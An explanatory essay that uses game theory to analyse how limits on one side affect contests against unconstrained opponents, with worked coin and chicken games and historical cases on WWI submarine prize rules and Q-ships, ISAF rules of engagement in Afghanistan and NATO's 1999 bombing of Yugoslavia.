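# Constrained agents facing unconstrained adversaries in war, cyber defence, markets and AI

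## When a limit on one side helps the other

In many contests one side keeps to a limit that the other ignores. Soldiers follow the law of war while fighting a militia that hides among civilians. A company's security staff may not break into the computers used to attack them. Some funds trade by published rules against traders who follow none. Robots stop before they hit a person, and AI models refuse certain requests no matter who makes them.

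A limit on one side's options can hurt that side, make no difference, or help it, depending on the contest. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, explains much of this variation with small examples and a little arithmetic.

A constraint is a rule, law, order or built-in limit that rules out some of an agent's actions or caps how often the agent may take them. An unconstrained adversary is an opponent who is not subject to that limit or ignores it. Few adversaries are free of every limit. For example, a criminal hacker who ignores the law still has a limited budget and may have to follow a boss's orders.

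### Value, exploitability and the cost of a constraint

In a zero-sum game, whatever one side gains, the other loses. A strategy is a plan that covers every situation that could come up in the game. In a mixed strategy, the player chooses among actions at random, with probabilities the player sets. A best response is a strategy that does best against the opponent's strategy. The players' strategies form an equilibrium when each is a best response to the others, so nobody can gain by changing strategy alone.

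Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, explains the value of a zero-sum game by way of a pessimist. She assumes that whatever strategy she picks, her opponent will find the reply that hurts her most. She can still look for the strategy whose worst case is the least bad, and the payoff in that worst case is hers for certain. Her opponent can reason the same way from his side and look for the strategy that holds her to as little as possible. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two calculations give the same number:

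max over her strategies of (min over his replies of her payoff) = min over his strategies of (max over her replies of her payoff)

That number is the value of the game. Conitzer points out that if she were averaging less, she should switch to the strategy that guarantees it, and if she were averaging more, her opponent should switch to the strategy that limits her to it.

A player can do badly by choosing a poor strategy or by having too few options. Exploitability measures the first problem, as the gap between the value of the game and what a strategy earns against the opponent who plays best against it. The loss from a constraint is the fall in the payoff a player can guarantee once the constraint applies. A chess player who has agreed never to move her queen may play perfectly within that rule and still lose every game. Her exploitability within the restricted game is zero, but her loss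 from the constraint is enormous. Better training would not help her, so it is useful to know which of the two problems a losing side has.

In a two-player zero-sum game, a constraint can never raise the value for the player who has it. Each of her strategies, mixed ones included, has a worst-case payoff, and the largest of these is the payoff she can guarantee. A constraint removes some strategies but doesn't change the worst cases of the rest, because those depend only on the strategy itself and on the opponent's options, which stay the same. Her guaranteed payoff therefore cannot rise. It stays the same if at least one of the strategies that achieved it remains, and otherwise it falls. So a ban does not lower her guaranteed payoff when some optimal strategy never used the forbidden action. A cap works the same way, since it removes the mixtures that use an action too often.

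An option can count as "used" even if the player never carries it out, because a strategy includes plans for situations that may not arise. Suppose an intruder can enter a building or stay away, in which case nobody gains or loses. If he enters, the guard can shoot, which is worth +1 to the guard and -1 to the intruder, or hold fire, which reverses the numbers. The intruder stays away because the guard would shoot, so the guard never fires. A ban on firing would still hurt the guard, because the intruder would then enter and the guard's payoff would drop from 0 to -1.

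An action can have no place in optimal play and still earn well against a poor opponent. Banning it doesn't change the payoff an agent can guarantee itself, but the agent wins less against poor opponents. Measuring a constraint only by how much it lowers the guaranteed payoff misses this loss.

### Matching pennies

Two players each show one side of a coin. The first, the matcher, wins 1 if the sides match and loses 1 if they do not. If she shows tails with probability p, she earns 2p - 1 on average against an opponent who always shows tails, and 1 - 2p against one who always shows heads. Her worst case is the lower of these two amounts. It is highest at p = 1/2, where both are 0, so the value of the game is 0.

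If she is forbidden to show tails, she has to show heads every time. The opponent then shows tails every time and she loses 1 a round, so the ban lowers the value of the game to her from 0 to -1.

A milder limit is a cap that lets her show tails at most a fraction q of the time, with q below one half. Her best strategy is to show tails as often as the cap allows, and the opponent's best reply is still to show tails always. She wins 1 point in a fraction q of the rounds and loses 1 point in the rest, so the value is q - (1 - q) = 2q - 1. She loses 0.2 points a round on average when q is 0.4, and 0.5 when q is 0.25. A cap at or above one half does not hurt her, since she can still mix evenly.

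The same example shows the difference between exploitability and the loss caused by the rule. Suppose the rule lets the matcher show tails at most 40% of the time, but she is too cautious and shows it only 10% of the time. Against the best reply, she loses 0.8 a round on average. The rule accounts for 0.2 of that loss. The other 0.6 is her exploitability, which she could eliminate by showing tails 40% of the time, as the rule allows.

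All of this assumes that the opponent knows about the ban. If he doesn't, and keeps mixing evenly between heads and tails, he matches her half the time whatever she does, so the ban does her no harm. But he may work it out if she shows heads fifty times in a row.

The opponent's doubt about whether she is under the ban also protects her. Suppose he faces many matchers, some under the ban and some free, and cannot tell them apart. As long as fewer than half are under the ban, the free ones can show tails often enough to bring the overall rate of tails up to one half. He then gains nothing by favouring heads or tails, and in equilibrium he keeps mixing evenly, so the matchers under the ban break even. Once they are in the majority, he does best to show tails every time. They then lose 1 a round, while the free matchers show tails and win 1. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas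 Schelling (1960) observed that in a zero-sum game a player can benefit from the opponent's firm belief about how she will play, but only if that belief is wrong.

### Chicken and the prisoner's dilemma

The proof about the list applies to every game, zero-sum or not, so a constraint on one player can never raise the payoff she can guarantee. In a zero-sum game, the opponent pushes her down to exactly that payoff by pursuing his own interests. But when the two sides' interests partly overlap, he may not want to do that, and then the guaranteed payoff is a poor forecast of the outcome.

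Chicken is the standard case. Two drivers head toward each other, and each can swerve or go straight. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the driver whose choices label the rows.

| | He swerves | He goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| She swerves | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| She goes straight | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without limits, the game has three equilibria: she swerves and he goes straight, he swerves and she goes straight, or each tosses a fair coin to decide and averages 2. If her steering jams so that she can only go straight, and he can see this, he gets 1 by swerving and 0 by going straight. He therefore swerves, and she gets 4, the most the game offers. If instead her car has a device that always swerves, and he can see this, he gets 4 by going straight and 3 by swerving. He therefore goes straight, and she gets 1.

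Her guaranteed payoffs move in the opposite direction. Without either limit, she can guarantee herself 1 by swerving. Jammed steering reduces that guarantee to 0, while the device leaves it at 1. Anyone who compared the two limits only by their effect on her guaranteed payoff would choose the wrong one, unless they had reason to fear that the other driver might not look or might have jammed steering himself.

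In the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects whom the police question separately, each player can cooperate with the other or defect.

| | He cooperates | He defects |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| She defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each of them gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1. A ban that stops only her from defecting lowers her payoff to 0 and raises his to 5. Secrecy protected her in the pennies game, but it doesn't here, because he would defect whether or not he knew of the ban. A ban on both raises each payoff from 1 to 3, although a ban on either player alone would hurt that player. This is consistent with the proof, which took the opponent's options as fixed. In a zero-sum game, no pair of limits could benefit both sides, because one side's gain is the other's loss. Even in this game, each side still has a reason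 to cheat, so the pair of limits is unlikely to last unless each can detect the other's breaches.

### Binding oneself

The jammed steering is an accident, but it works as a commitment, which is a limit on one's own future choices that others can see and that is hard to undo. Schelling made commitment central to his account of bargaining and described the paradox that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

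His plainest example is the sale of a house. The seller knows the house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, who would like to pay $16,000. Telling the seller so achieves little. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At a price of $17,000 the house would now cost him $22,000, so he will not pay it, and he can prove this by showing the seller the bet. The seller can take $16,000 or keep the house. The buyer has gained up to $4,000 by making one of his own options worse.

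Schelling described how this can fail. The seller might find the third party and pay a modest sum to cancel the bet. Both sides may be able to bind themselves, and if each signs a commitment by letter before the other's letter arrives, they end up committed to incompatible prices and there is no sale. One side may also be better able to bind itself than the other. A democratic government can do so through public opinion in a way that a totalitarian one perhaps cannot. Finally, a player may commit to a demand that the other side cannot meet.

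A law can help the people it restricts. An American president's negotiators have trouble holding a position if their foreign counterparts think they would rather give way than go home with nothing. Schelling noted that if a statute fixes the position, and Congress will not meet in time to change it, the other side can see that the negotiators cannot give way. A severe penalty for paying blackmail can protect likely victims for the same reason. Schelling also passed on an unofficial report from the Korean War that the US Treasury, when it blocked Communist China's financial assets, knowingly blocked some non-Communist assets as well, so that nobody could extort money from the owners by threatening relatives still in China.

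A small game from Conitzer shows how much a limit of this kind can be worth, and that capping an action may work better than banning it. One player (she) chooses Up or Down, and the other (he) chooses Left or Right. Up gives her 1 if he goes Left and 3 if he goes Right, while Down gives her 0 if he goes Left and 2 if he goes Right. He gets 1 for answering Up with Left or Down with Right, and 0 otherwise. Up is better for her whatever he does, so she plays it, he goes Left, and each gets 1. If she can bind herself to Down, he goes Right and she gets 2. Just telling him that she will play Down does not work, because she would always gain 1 by going back to Up, and he knows it.

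She can do better still by committing to a mixture. If she plays Down 51 per cent of the time, Right remains his better response, and she averages 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49. As the share of Down shrinks towards one half, her payoff approaches 2.5. He must know the odds but not the outcome of each draw, because if he saw her action before choosing, she could never average more than 2. A ban on Up is therefore worth 1 to her, and a cap on Up just below one half is worth nearly 1.5. In matching pennies, a cap just below one half on showing tails causes a small loss. The difference comes from what the other player wants, not from the caps themselves.

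In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) compared two-player games in which both sides choose at once with versions in which one player, the leader, commits first and the other makes a best reply. They showed that leading is an advantage, a result that *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) states in terms of the range of equilibrium payoffs. The leader's lowest payoff is no lower than that player's lowest without commitment, and the leader's highest is no lower than the highest without commitment. In a game of chicken whose three simultaneous-move equilibria give a player 1, 2 or 4, a leader gets 4.

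Being able to commit to a strategy may give no advantage. Conitzer notes that in a zero-sum game the best strategy to commit to is the one that guarantees the value of the game, so being able to commit adds nothing. In the prisoner's dilemma the best fixed action to commit to is defection, which the player would have chosen anyway. Von Stengel and Zamir found that most of their conclusions no longer hold with three or more players. This seriously limits how far those conclusions apply to wars or markets, where allies, courts and bystanders also make choices.

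More importantly for limits imposed from outside, the result applies to a leader who chooses her own commitment. Legislators, commanders and engineers choose limits to spare civilians, protect customers or avoid accidents, and the action a limit leaves open may not be the one a shrewd leader would have committed to. In Chicken, for example, any sensible traffic law would forbid driving straight at the other car. That ban visibly and firmly commits the driver to giving way, which leaves her with a payoff of 1.

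A law can also go wrong by being unconditional. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma one player has to move first, and the other can bind herself to copy his move. He then gets 3 if he cooperates and 1 if he defects, so he cooperates and both get 3. This is reciprocity, which means keeping to a limit as long as the other side does and answering violations in kind. Schelling distinguished such commitments to a course of reaction, his threats and promises, from commitments to a course of action. A law that bans her from defecting under any circumstances also prevents her from answering his defection, so he defects and she gets 0.

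### What the opponent can see

Commitment works because the opponent knows about it, and game theorists have disagreed about how accurate that knowledge must be. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in observing the first mover's choice eliminates the advantage of moving first. Conitzer's game shows why. Suppose he sees her choice correctly 99 times in 100 and is sure that she will play Down. If he sees Up, he assumes it is an error and still goes Right. She can then play Up and get 3. So no equilibrium has her choosing Down with certainty, and the players return to Up and Left. Morgan and Vardy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, reached a similar result for a follower whose payoff falls slightly if he looks at the first mover's choice. In many standard games, the payoffs are then the same as if he could not see the choice at all.

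However, van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, showed that Bagwell's conclusion depends on excluding mixed strategies. If they are allowed, his game always has an equilibrium close to the full-commitment outcome when the noise is small. Laboratory evidence tends to support them. The experiment *Perfect versus imperfect observability* used four versions of a game similar to Bagwell's, with signals of differing quality, and experienced players did not behave as he predicted.

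The worry applies best to limits that a player adopts, and could drop, in private. If a statute forbids Up and a court enforces it, she cannot secretly return to Up, and her opponent can rely on the statute without watching her. A public, enforced law is therefore a stronger commitment than most resolutions, whether that helps or hurts her.

### Four questions to put to any limit

In a zero-sum contest, a limit does no harm, however severe it looks, if the constrained side's best unrestricted strategy would not use the forbidden action, even as a threat held in reserve. This is harder to establish for a war or a market than for a coin game, because nobody can calculate the best unrestricted strategy. What the unconstrained side is doing may be a mistake that the limit keeps the other side from making, though people tend to assume that it works.

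An opponent can read a published law, and he may work out a secret order from a few months of watching. Whether the limited player should want the opponent to know of the limit depends on the game. The matcher who cannot show tails wants secrecy, the driver with jammed steering wants the widest publicity, and in the prisoner's dilemma it makes no difference. A single conflict can call for both secrecy and publicity. Schelling pointed out that a commander in a limited war may want the enemy to know exactly which limits he means to keep, and within those limits send out his aircraft at random so that the enemy learns as little as possible.

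Many limits apply only in certain circumstances, so it matters a good deal whether the opponent can create those circumstances. In the earlier game of matching pennies, imagine the matcher may not show tails when a bell rings. If the bell rings by chance in one round out of ten, and both players hear it, the ban lowers her result by a tenth of a point per round on average. If the opponent can ring the bell without losing any points, he rings it every round, and she loses a full point each time, as she would under an unconditional ban. If each ring loses him more than he gains from it, he doesn't ring. A safety filter, which replaces a robot's proposed action when that action would lead to a safety violation, is a conditional limit of this kind, and another machine may be able to trigger it by driving into the robot's path.

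A constraint that hurts a player inside the game can still benefit her overall if people outside it reward her restraint. A matcher who loses 1 a round because of a ban comes out ahead if keeping to it gains her 1.5 a round from someone who is not playing, such as an ally, a customer or a court. Schelling thought pure conflict was a special case, which in war would arise only in a war of complete extermination, so such rewards ought to be common. But they are easy to claim and hard to measure, and they may go to someone other than the person the constraint harms. For example, a government can gain an ally's goodwill from a rule that puts its own soldiers at greater risk.

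## Submarines, prize rules and disguised warships, 1914 to 1917

The prize rules were customs that protected merchant seamen in wartime. Under these rules, a warship could stop and search an enemy merchant ship, but could sink it only after establishing that it carried contraband (roughly, goods of military use) and providing for the crew's survival (Karau, 2023, *Submarines and Submarine Warfare*).

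A cruiser could do all this at little risk, because it outgunned any freighter and had enough men to put some aboard a captured ship and sail it to port. In a June 1913 paper sent to Winston Churchill, then the minister in charge of the Royal Navy, Admiral Lord Fisher wrote that a submarine, by contrast, "cannot capture the merchant ship; she has no spare hands" for a prize crew (quoted in Terraine, *The U-Boat Wars, 1916-1945*). He argued in effect that submarines could fight a war on trade only by ignoring the rules. According to Dovkants (2015), Churchill did not believe a "civilised power" would ever do this.

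To follow the prize rules, a submarine had to surface. Encyclopedia Britannica's *Submarine Campaigns*, written soon after the war, explains that a merchant ship could run away if the submarine surfaced at a distance, while a submarine that surfaced close by was within range of any gun the ship carried. It then had to stay on the surface while someone examined the ship's papers and the crew climbed into the lifeboats. A single shell through the hull could stop it from diving, and underwater it could manage only 8 or 9 knots for about an hour.

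The danger therefore depended on what the other ship was, and the submarine's commander could not be sure of that until he had exposed his submarine. The duty to stop and search was a conditional limit, and the opponent could trigger it with as little as an old coal ship and a hidden gun.

### Armed merchant ships and Q-ships

Britain began by putting guns on ordinary merchant ships. Karau notes that early in the war, U-boats (German submarines) carried such light guns that even a lightly armed freighter could outgun them. Between January 1916 and late January 1917, submarines attacked 310 armed merchant ships, of which 236 escaped, and 302 unarmed ones, of which only 67 escaped. Armed ships may also have been faster or larger on average, so the guns may not explain the whole difference. Of the ships lost, submarines sank 205 of the 235 unarmed ships with gunfire or explosive charges, but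 torpedoed 62 of the 74 armed ones without warning.

The Admiralty did not allow these ships to hide their guns until December 1916, so a careful U-boat commander could often see whether a ship was armed. The decoys, later called Q-ships, depended on hiding their guns. They were coal ships, trawlers, tramp steamers and sailing vessels with naval crews. Dovkants describes guns behind the false sides of dummy cabins and inside lifeboats that split open. The sailors wore second-hand civilian clothes and did not salute. A blackboard listed the ship's false name, port and cargo in case a German officer asked.

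When a submarine challenged a disguised warship, some of the warship's crew, called the "panic party", rowed away as if abandoning ship. The gunners stayed hidden, sometimes under shellfire, until the submarine came close enough to hit. In July 1915 the small coal ship Prince Charles sank U 36 this way, opening fire at 600 yards. The trick worked because U-boat commanders gave crews time to leave and then approached to sink the ship.

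The best-known action took place on 19 August 1915, the day a U-boat sank the liner Arabic off Ireland and killed more than 40 people. The decoy Baralong, flying the flag of the neutral United States, picked up a distress call from the freighter Nicosian, which U 27 was shelling. Baralong's commander, Godfrey Herbert, hid his ship behind the freighter. When the submarine came out past the freighter's bow, his marines shot at it with rifles and his gunners fired 34 shells. U 27 sank in just over a minute.

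Some of the Germans swam to the Nicosian and climbed aboard. Herbert reported that his marines found six men there, mortally wounded by shells. Witnesses said the marines had shot unarmed survivors, and the Royal Navy's official account agreed, stating that the marines acted "in hot blood" and "shot them all at sight". Herbert later confirmed this in a memoir. According to Encyclopedia Britannica, American cattlemen on the freighter threw the Germans overboard, but the navy's own admission is better evidence.

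### How many submarines the decoys sank

In the latest count, Q-ships sank ten submarines: four in 1915, two in 1916 and four in 1917. Trawlers working with a British submarine sank two more in 1915. Michael Lowrey, who is developing a database of the war's U-boats, gave these figures in a forum discussion started by Cains (2023). Older counts are higher. Encyclopedia Britannica gives 13, and the naval history page *World War 1 at Sea* lists 15 confirmed sinkings, including the two by trawlers and submarines.

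The submarines Lowrey credits to decoys make up 6 or 7 per cent of the 178 combat losses given in the German U-boat Museum's *Imperial German Navy*. Karau gives 229 submarines lost in all, which would make the share about 5 per cent. The share was much larger at first. Decoys sank six, or about a third, of the 17 submarines that Encyclopedia Britannica counts as destroyed between February 1915 and January 1916.

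German commanders quickly learned to counter the Q-ships. Lowrey notes that in 1915 the Q-ships sank U-boats without taking any damage. In all four of the 1917 sinkings the Q-ship was badly damaged, and one, the Lady Olive, also sank. Other contributors to the discussion describe U-boat commanders surfacing with the sun in the hidden gunners' eyes, shelling from a distance, and sharing descriptions of decoys they had survived. Britain put about 190 decoys into service and lost 38, though some of the 38 had already returned to other duties when they were lost.

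*World War 1 at Sea* argues that the decoys also protected ordinary ships, because a commander who feared a trap might leave a harmless freighter alone. This is plausible but hard to measure. But the same fear could also lead him to torpedo the freighter while submerged, with its crew still on board. One contributor to the forum says that such attacks became more or less standard after the Baralong incident. The figures for 1916 do not support this, since submarines still sank most unarmed ships with guns and explosives, which they could use only on the surface.

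### Did exploitation end German restraint?

On 4 February 1915, Germany declared the waters around Britain and Ireland a war zone and announced its first campaign of attacks without warning. Karau lists armed merchant ships, Q-ships and the British use of neutral flags among the reasons for the campaign, and says Germany used the British blockade as its justification. The blockade was already stopping food as well as weapons. Q-ships can't have played much part in this first decision, because no decoy sank a submarine until June.

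In the months when the decoys were most successful, Germany became more restrained. After a U-boat sank the liner Lusitania in May 1915, killing 1,198 people, the United States protested strongly, and in June the Kaiser forbade attacks on large passenger ships. After the sinkings of 19 August, the naval staff had what Encyclopedia Britannica calls a strong argument for unrestricted warfare, since decoys and armed merchant ships had made surfacing more dangerous, but the Kaiser sided with his chancellor. On 30 August, eleven days after the Baralong incident, new orders forbade sinking any liner without warning and without regard for the passengers' safety.

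American pressure also decided the next dispute. In March 1916 a U-boat torpedoed the Channel steamer Sussex, which had 25 Americans on board. President Woodrow Wilson threatened to break off relations, and Germany ordered its submarines to follow the prize rules. Admiral Scheer, who commanded the main fleet, thought it pointless to attack trade under those rules and withdrew his submarines from the war on trade.

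He had underestimated what they could do within the rules. In October 1916 the naval staff ordered all its flotillas to resume the campaign under prize law. Encyclopedia Britannica gives average sinkings of 153,521 tons a month from February to September 1916, and 346,405 tons a month from October to January. It estimates that a submarine sank about 16,000 tons a voyage in the restricted period. In 1917, with no restrictions, a large U-boat averaged about 8,000 tons and the smaller types about 3,000. Convoys account for part of that fall, and commanders had not always kept to the rules in 1916. Even so, these figures are hard to reconcile with the view that the rules had made the submarine useless.

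### The Holtzendorff memorandum

On 22 December 1916 Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff, the chief of the naval staff, wrote to Field Marshal Hindenburg asking for unrestricted submarine warfare, meaning attacks without warning on all shipping bound for Britain, including neutral ships. In the letter, *Unrestricted Submarine Warfare* (1916), he promised that Britain would sue for peace within five months.

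Holtzendorff estimated that about 10.75 million tons of shipping supplied Britain, some 3 million of it neutral. Sinking 600,000 tons a month for five months would remove 3 million tons, and he expected fear to keep away at least two-fifths of the neutral ships, or another 1.2 million tons. The combined loss would be 4.2 million tons, or 39 per cent of the total. Under the existing restrictions he expected to sink 400,000 tons a month, or about 18 per cent of the total over five months, which he thought too little to force a surrender. More than half of the extra reduction in shipping he hoped for would therefore come from frightening neutral ships away.

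The letter's main reasons were a poor world harvest, Britain's dependence on imported food, and the fear that a longer war would exhaust Germany. It does not mention decoys, and it mentions armed merchant ships only to argue that permission to sink them on sight would just offset the drop in tonnage sunk that further arming would cause. Exploitation of the prize rules may have made naval officers keener to abandon them, but it was at most a minor reason for the final decision.

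Holtzendorff accepted the risk of war with the United States because he thought American ships, troops and money could make little difference before Britain gave in. The Spectator (1917) reported that the German official Karl Helfferich had warned in a secret memorandum of February 1916 that the reaction to such a campaign might hurt Germany more than the campaign could hurt Britain. By January 1917 Hindenburg no longer worried about this. On the day before the decision he said "The situation cannot get any worse," according to a note to the US Navy's edition of the letter, *Chief of the Admiralty Staff Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff, German Imperial Marine*.

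### What abandoning the rules achieved

The campaign began on 1 February 1917. Karau gives the tonnage sunk in each of the first six months.

| Month in 1917 | Tons sunk |
|---|---|
| February | 520,412 |
| March | 564,497 |
| April | 860,334 |
| May | 616,316 |
| June | 696,725 |
| July | 555,514 |

The submarines sank an average of about 652,000 tons a month over the first five months, which beat Holtzendorff's target, but Britain did not sue for peace. Encyclopedia Britannica compares his forecast of a 39 per cent fall with an actual fall of 9.1 per cent in British shipping by June. This comparison makes Britain's position look somewhat better than it was, because his forecast was for traffic reaching British ports, while the 9.1 per cent is for the size of the British merchant fleet. In April one in four ships that left Britain did not come back, and if that had continued, Britain would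 probably have been down by November to the minimum it could live on.

In desperation, Britain began sending merchant ships in convoys, groups escorted by warships. The system took months to organise. The Past's *The Kaiser’s U-boats* puts Allied losses at 6 million tons in 1917, an average of 500,000 tons a month, and at about 300,000 tons a month in 1918, a rate the Allies could sustain. ibiblio's *Submarines in World War I* says ocean convoys did more than anything else to reduce the losses.

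The United States broke off relations with Germany on 3 February 1917 and declared war in April. From May its destroyers helped escort convoys. Holtzendorff had also expected a shortage of ships to keep American soldiers from reaching Europe in large numbers. But U-boats sank no ship carrying American troops to Europe until February 1918, when one torpedoed the British liner Tuscania. Most of the people on board survived.

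A limit can be worth keeping even when an opponent exploits it. By keeping the prize rules, Germany lost perhaps a dozen submarines to decoys over the whole war and sank somewhat less shipping. Monthly sinkings nearly doubled once it dropped the rules, though it also had more submarines by then. But restraint had helped keep the world's most powerful neutral country out of the war. The navy may have valued this benefit so little because its submarine crews ran the extra risk while the German state as a whole benefited.

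Karau judges that bringing the United States into the war sealed Germany's defeat, and Havern (2020), in *Ensuring the Lifeline to Victory*, likewise traces that defeat to a decision based on "a flawed calculus". Nobody can prove that Germany would have done better by keeping to the rules, because the United States might have joined the war later for other reasons and the blockade might have worn Germany down anyway.

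### The London Protocol and the Dönitz judgment

After the war the naval powers tried to keep the old rule and apply it explicitly to submarines, first in a treaty of 1930 and again in the London Protocol of 1936, which Germany joined. Nuremberg Media's *Court Presented With Order Banning U Boats to Save Sunken Ship Crews* (2021) reproduces the text, which required submarines to follow the same rules as surface ships. A submarine could not sink a merchant ship without first putting its passengers, crew and papers in a place of safety, unless the ship persistently refused to stop or actively resisted a search.

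This left a submarine as exposed as it had been in 1915. The exception for resistance was of little use against a decoy, since a commander would learn of the resistance only when the hidden guns opened fire. The 1930 treaty also left out an earlier proposal to prosecute offenders as criminals, which weakened it further. Defence counsel later pointed out this omission at Nuremberg, in a speech published by the Harvard Law School Nuremberg Trials Project.

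Germany wrote the limits into its own prize regulations before the Second World War, and its submarines began the war bound by them. Within about three months, U-boat crews had orders not to rescue survivors and to think only of their own boat and their next success. In May 1940 the British Admiralty announced that its forces would sink all vessels at night in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway. The United States waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific from its first day in the war.

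The Allies' own conduct became an issue when the Nuremberg tribunal tried Karl Dönitz, who had commanded Germany's submarines and later its whole navy. The judgment, which PHDN reproduces, held that a commander who could not rescue a merchant ship's crew had to let the ship go. By that standard, Dönitz's orders against rescue violated the Protocol. But the judges cited the British order and the American admiral Chester Nimitz's testimony about the Pacific, and declined to base any part of Dönitz's sentence on his breaches of the law of submarine warfare.

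## Rules of engagement in Afghanistan and the use of civilians as cover

Soldiers who fight guerrillas struggle to tell fighters from civilians, much as a U-boat commander could not tell a freighter from a decoy until he had surfaced. The guerrillas wear ordinary clothes and fire from ordinary houses that may still have families inside.

The law of war limits how soldiers may respond. *Limiting the use of force in Afghanistan*, a teaching case from the International Committee of the Red Cross, gives the basic rules. Under the rule of distinction, attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the direct military advantage. Attackers must also take all feasible precautions to spare civilians, including in their choice of weapons. An attack that kills civilians can therefore be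 lawful, and the law sets no numerical limit on civilian deaths.

Rules of engagement are a military command's orders on when, where and how its troops may use force. They are often stricter than the law of war, so a soldier can break them without committing a war crime. The Spokesman-Review notes that the senior officer in the theatre of war signs them, though people often blame lawyers for them. In Afghanistan, the restrictions that went beyond the law of war applied only to the foreign troops. The law of war itself bound both sides, though the Taliban often ignored it.

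### The directive of July 2009

The International Security Assistance Force (ISAF) was the NATO-led force that supported the Afghan government until 2014. In 2008 international forces killed 828 Afghan civilians, 39 per cent of that year's total and their highest toll of the war. These figures come from Christopher Kolenda's *Civilian Lives and the Fate of Campaigns*, published in War on the Rocks. Kolenda advised three ISAF commanders and helped to draft the reforms he assesses, so he is not a neutral witness.

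General Stanley McChrystal took command of ISAF in June 2009 and issued a tactical directive on 2 July. He warned that "we can defeat ourselves" and argued, mainly on military grounds, that killing Taliban fighters would not win the war if civilian deaths turned the population against ISAF.

The ICRC reproduces the parts of the rules that ISAF released. Troops could use air strikes, artillery and mortars against houses only under a few specified conditions. They could not enter or fire on a mosque or historical site except in self-defence, and were to leave any entry into Afghan homes to Afghan forces. Under an accompanying note, commanders could protect their soldiers' lives when no other option would counter the threat.

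A unit under fire can sometimes retreat, which narrows that exception. In *Limiting Civilian Casualties as Part of a Winning Strategy*, Felter and Shapiro (2017) relay a US Army Ranger officer's account of a platoon that took fire from a two-storey compound. One Ranger was badly wounded, and grenades and anti-tank rounds did not get through the thick walls. The platoon asked for a missile from a helicopter overhead, but its superiors refused and told it to withdraw.

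ISAF published its general policy but kept the exact conditions for a strike secret. The policy could win Afghans over only if they knew about it, but Taliban fighters who knew the conditions could have avoided ever meeting them. Fighters could still learn a good deal about the conditions by firing from a house and watching how ISAF responded.

General David Petraeus, who replaced McChrystal in July 2010, found that some lower commanders had added their own restrictions. They had reason to be cautious. One Ranger commander told Felter and Shapiro that his men obeyed partly because they feared an incident would shut down their whole task force. Like the over-cautious matcher in the coin game, these units lost more than the rule itself made them lose, and ISAF could avoid the extra loss without changing the rule.

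In a revised directive, which War on the Rocks dates to August 2010, Petraeus lifted the added restrictions and barred subordinates from imposing new ones. He also made protecting soldiers a moral imperative equal to protecting civilians. He was stricter than McChrystal in one respect, because troops now had to establish that no civilians were present before using air strikes or artillery, unless they were defending themselves.

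### When hiding among civilians pays

If an attacker holds back for fear of hurting civilians, its enemy has a reason to stay near them. Suppose the attacker gains G by destroying a target and expects the strike to kill H civilians. It strikes only if

G > w × H

where w is the weight it gives to each civilian death. The weight may come from law, orders, conscience or fear of making new enemies.

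The defender does not know G, the value the attacker places on a particular target, only that it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The defender loses 50 if his unit is struck. On open ground, the unit puts one civilian at risk. If he moves it into a village, it puts five at risk, and he loses 10 through reduced mobility and the villagers' anger.

The chance of a strike is 1 - wH/100, or zero once wH reaches 100. If w is 2, the attacker strikes 98 per cent of the time in the open and 90 per cent of the time in the village. Moving to the village reduces the defender's expected loss by 8 per cent of 50, which is 4. He loses 10 by moving, so he stays in the open. If w is 10, the chances are 90 and 50 per cent, and he moves because doing so reduces his expected loss by 20.

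| Weight on each civilian death | Chance of a strike in the open | Chance of a strike in the village | What moving saves the defender | His choice | Expected civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 90% | 4 | Stay in the open | 0.98 |
| 10 | 90% | 50% | 20 | Move | 2.5 |
| 20 | 80% | 0% | 40 | Move | 0 |
| 50 | 50% | 0% | 25 | Move | 0 |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 0 | Stay in the open | 0 |

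Increasing the weight w raises the benefit of shielding until w reaches 20. At that point the village gives complete protection, and further restraint only makes the open ground safer, so the advantage of moving to the village shrinks. When w exceeds 80, the defender goes back to the open ground.

In the last column, more civilians die when w is 10 than when it is 2, because the attacker strikes about half as often but each strike kills five people. With these numbers, moderate concern for civilians leads to more civilian deaths than either very little concern or a great deal. Different numbers would shift the range of w where this happens or eliminate it. For example, if moving into the village lowered the defender's payoff by more than 40, he would never do it.

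The model also assumes that the defender gains nothing from civilian deaths. Suppose instead that each death gains him 4 in recruits and foreign sympathy. When w is 2, he then expects to lose about 45 in the open and 37 in the village, including the loss from moving. He therefore moves into the village even though the attacker will almost certainly strike. An enemy may still hide behind civilians when the attacker cares little about them.

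Besides striking or holding off, real attackers can wait for the fighters to leave, use a smaller bomb or send in troops. Each of these options makes the village less useful as cover. Villagers can also flee or tell the attacker where the fighters sleep.

### Serbian forces under NATO bombing, 1999

From March to June 1999, NATO bombed Yugoslavia to stop Serbian forces from driving ethnic Albanians out of Kosovo. None of NATO's nineteen members was under attack, and their governments needed public support to continue the bombing, so they gave heavy weight to avoiding civilian deaths. Serbian forces scattered their tanks and trucks among villages, parked them beside houses and moved some near columns of refugees.

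On 14 April NATO pilots mistook refugees' vehicles near Djakovica for a military convoy and killed about 70 people. NATO then tightened its rules for attacking convoys. A month later it bombed a site at Korisa that it described as a military camp, killing more than 80 displaced Albanians. Human Rights Watch found some evidence that Serbian forces had put the Albanians there as shields.

Civilians in Belgrade also gathered on bridges, some wearing paper targets. They chose to be there, so their legal position differs from that of civilians who had no choice. NATO left the bridges in central Belgrade standing, though French objections to bombing them may be as good an explanation as the crowds.

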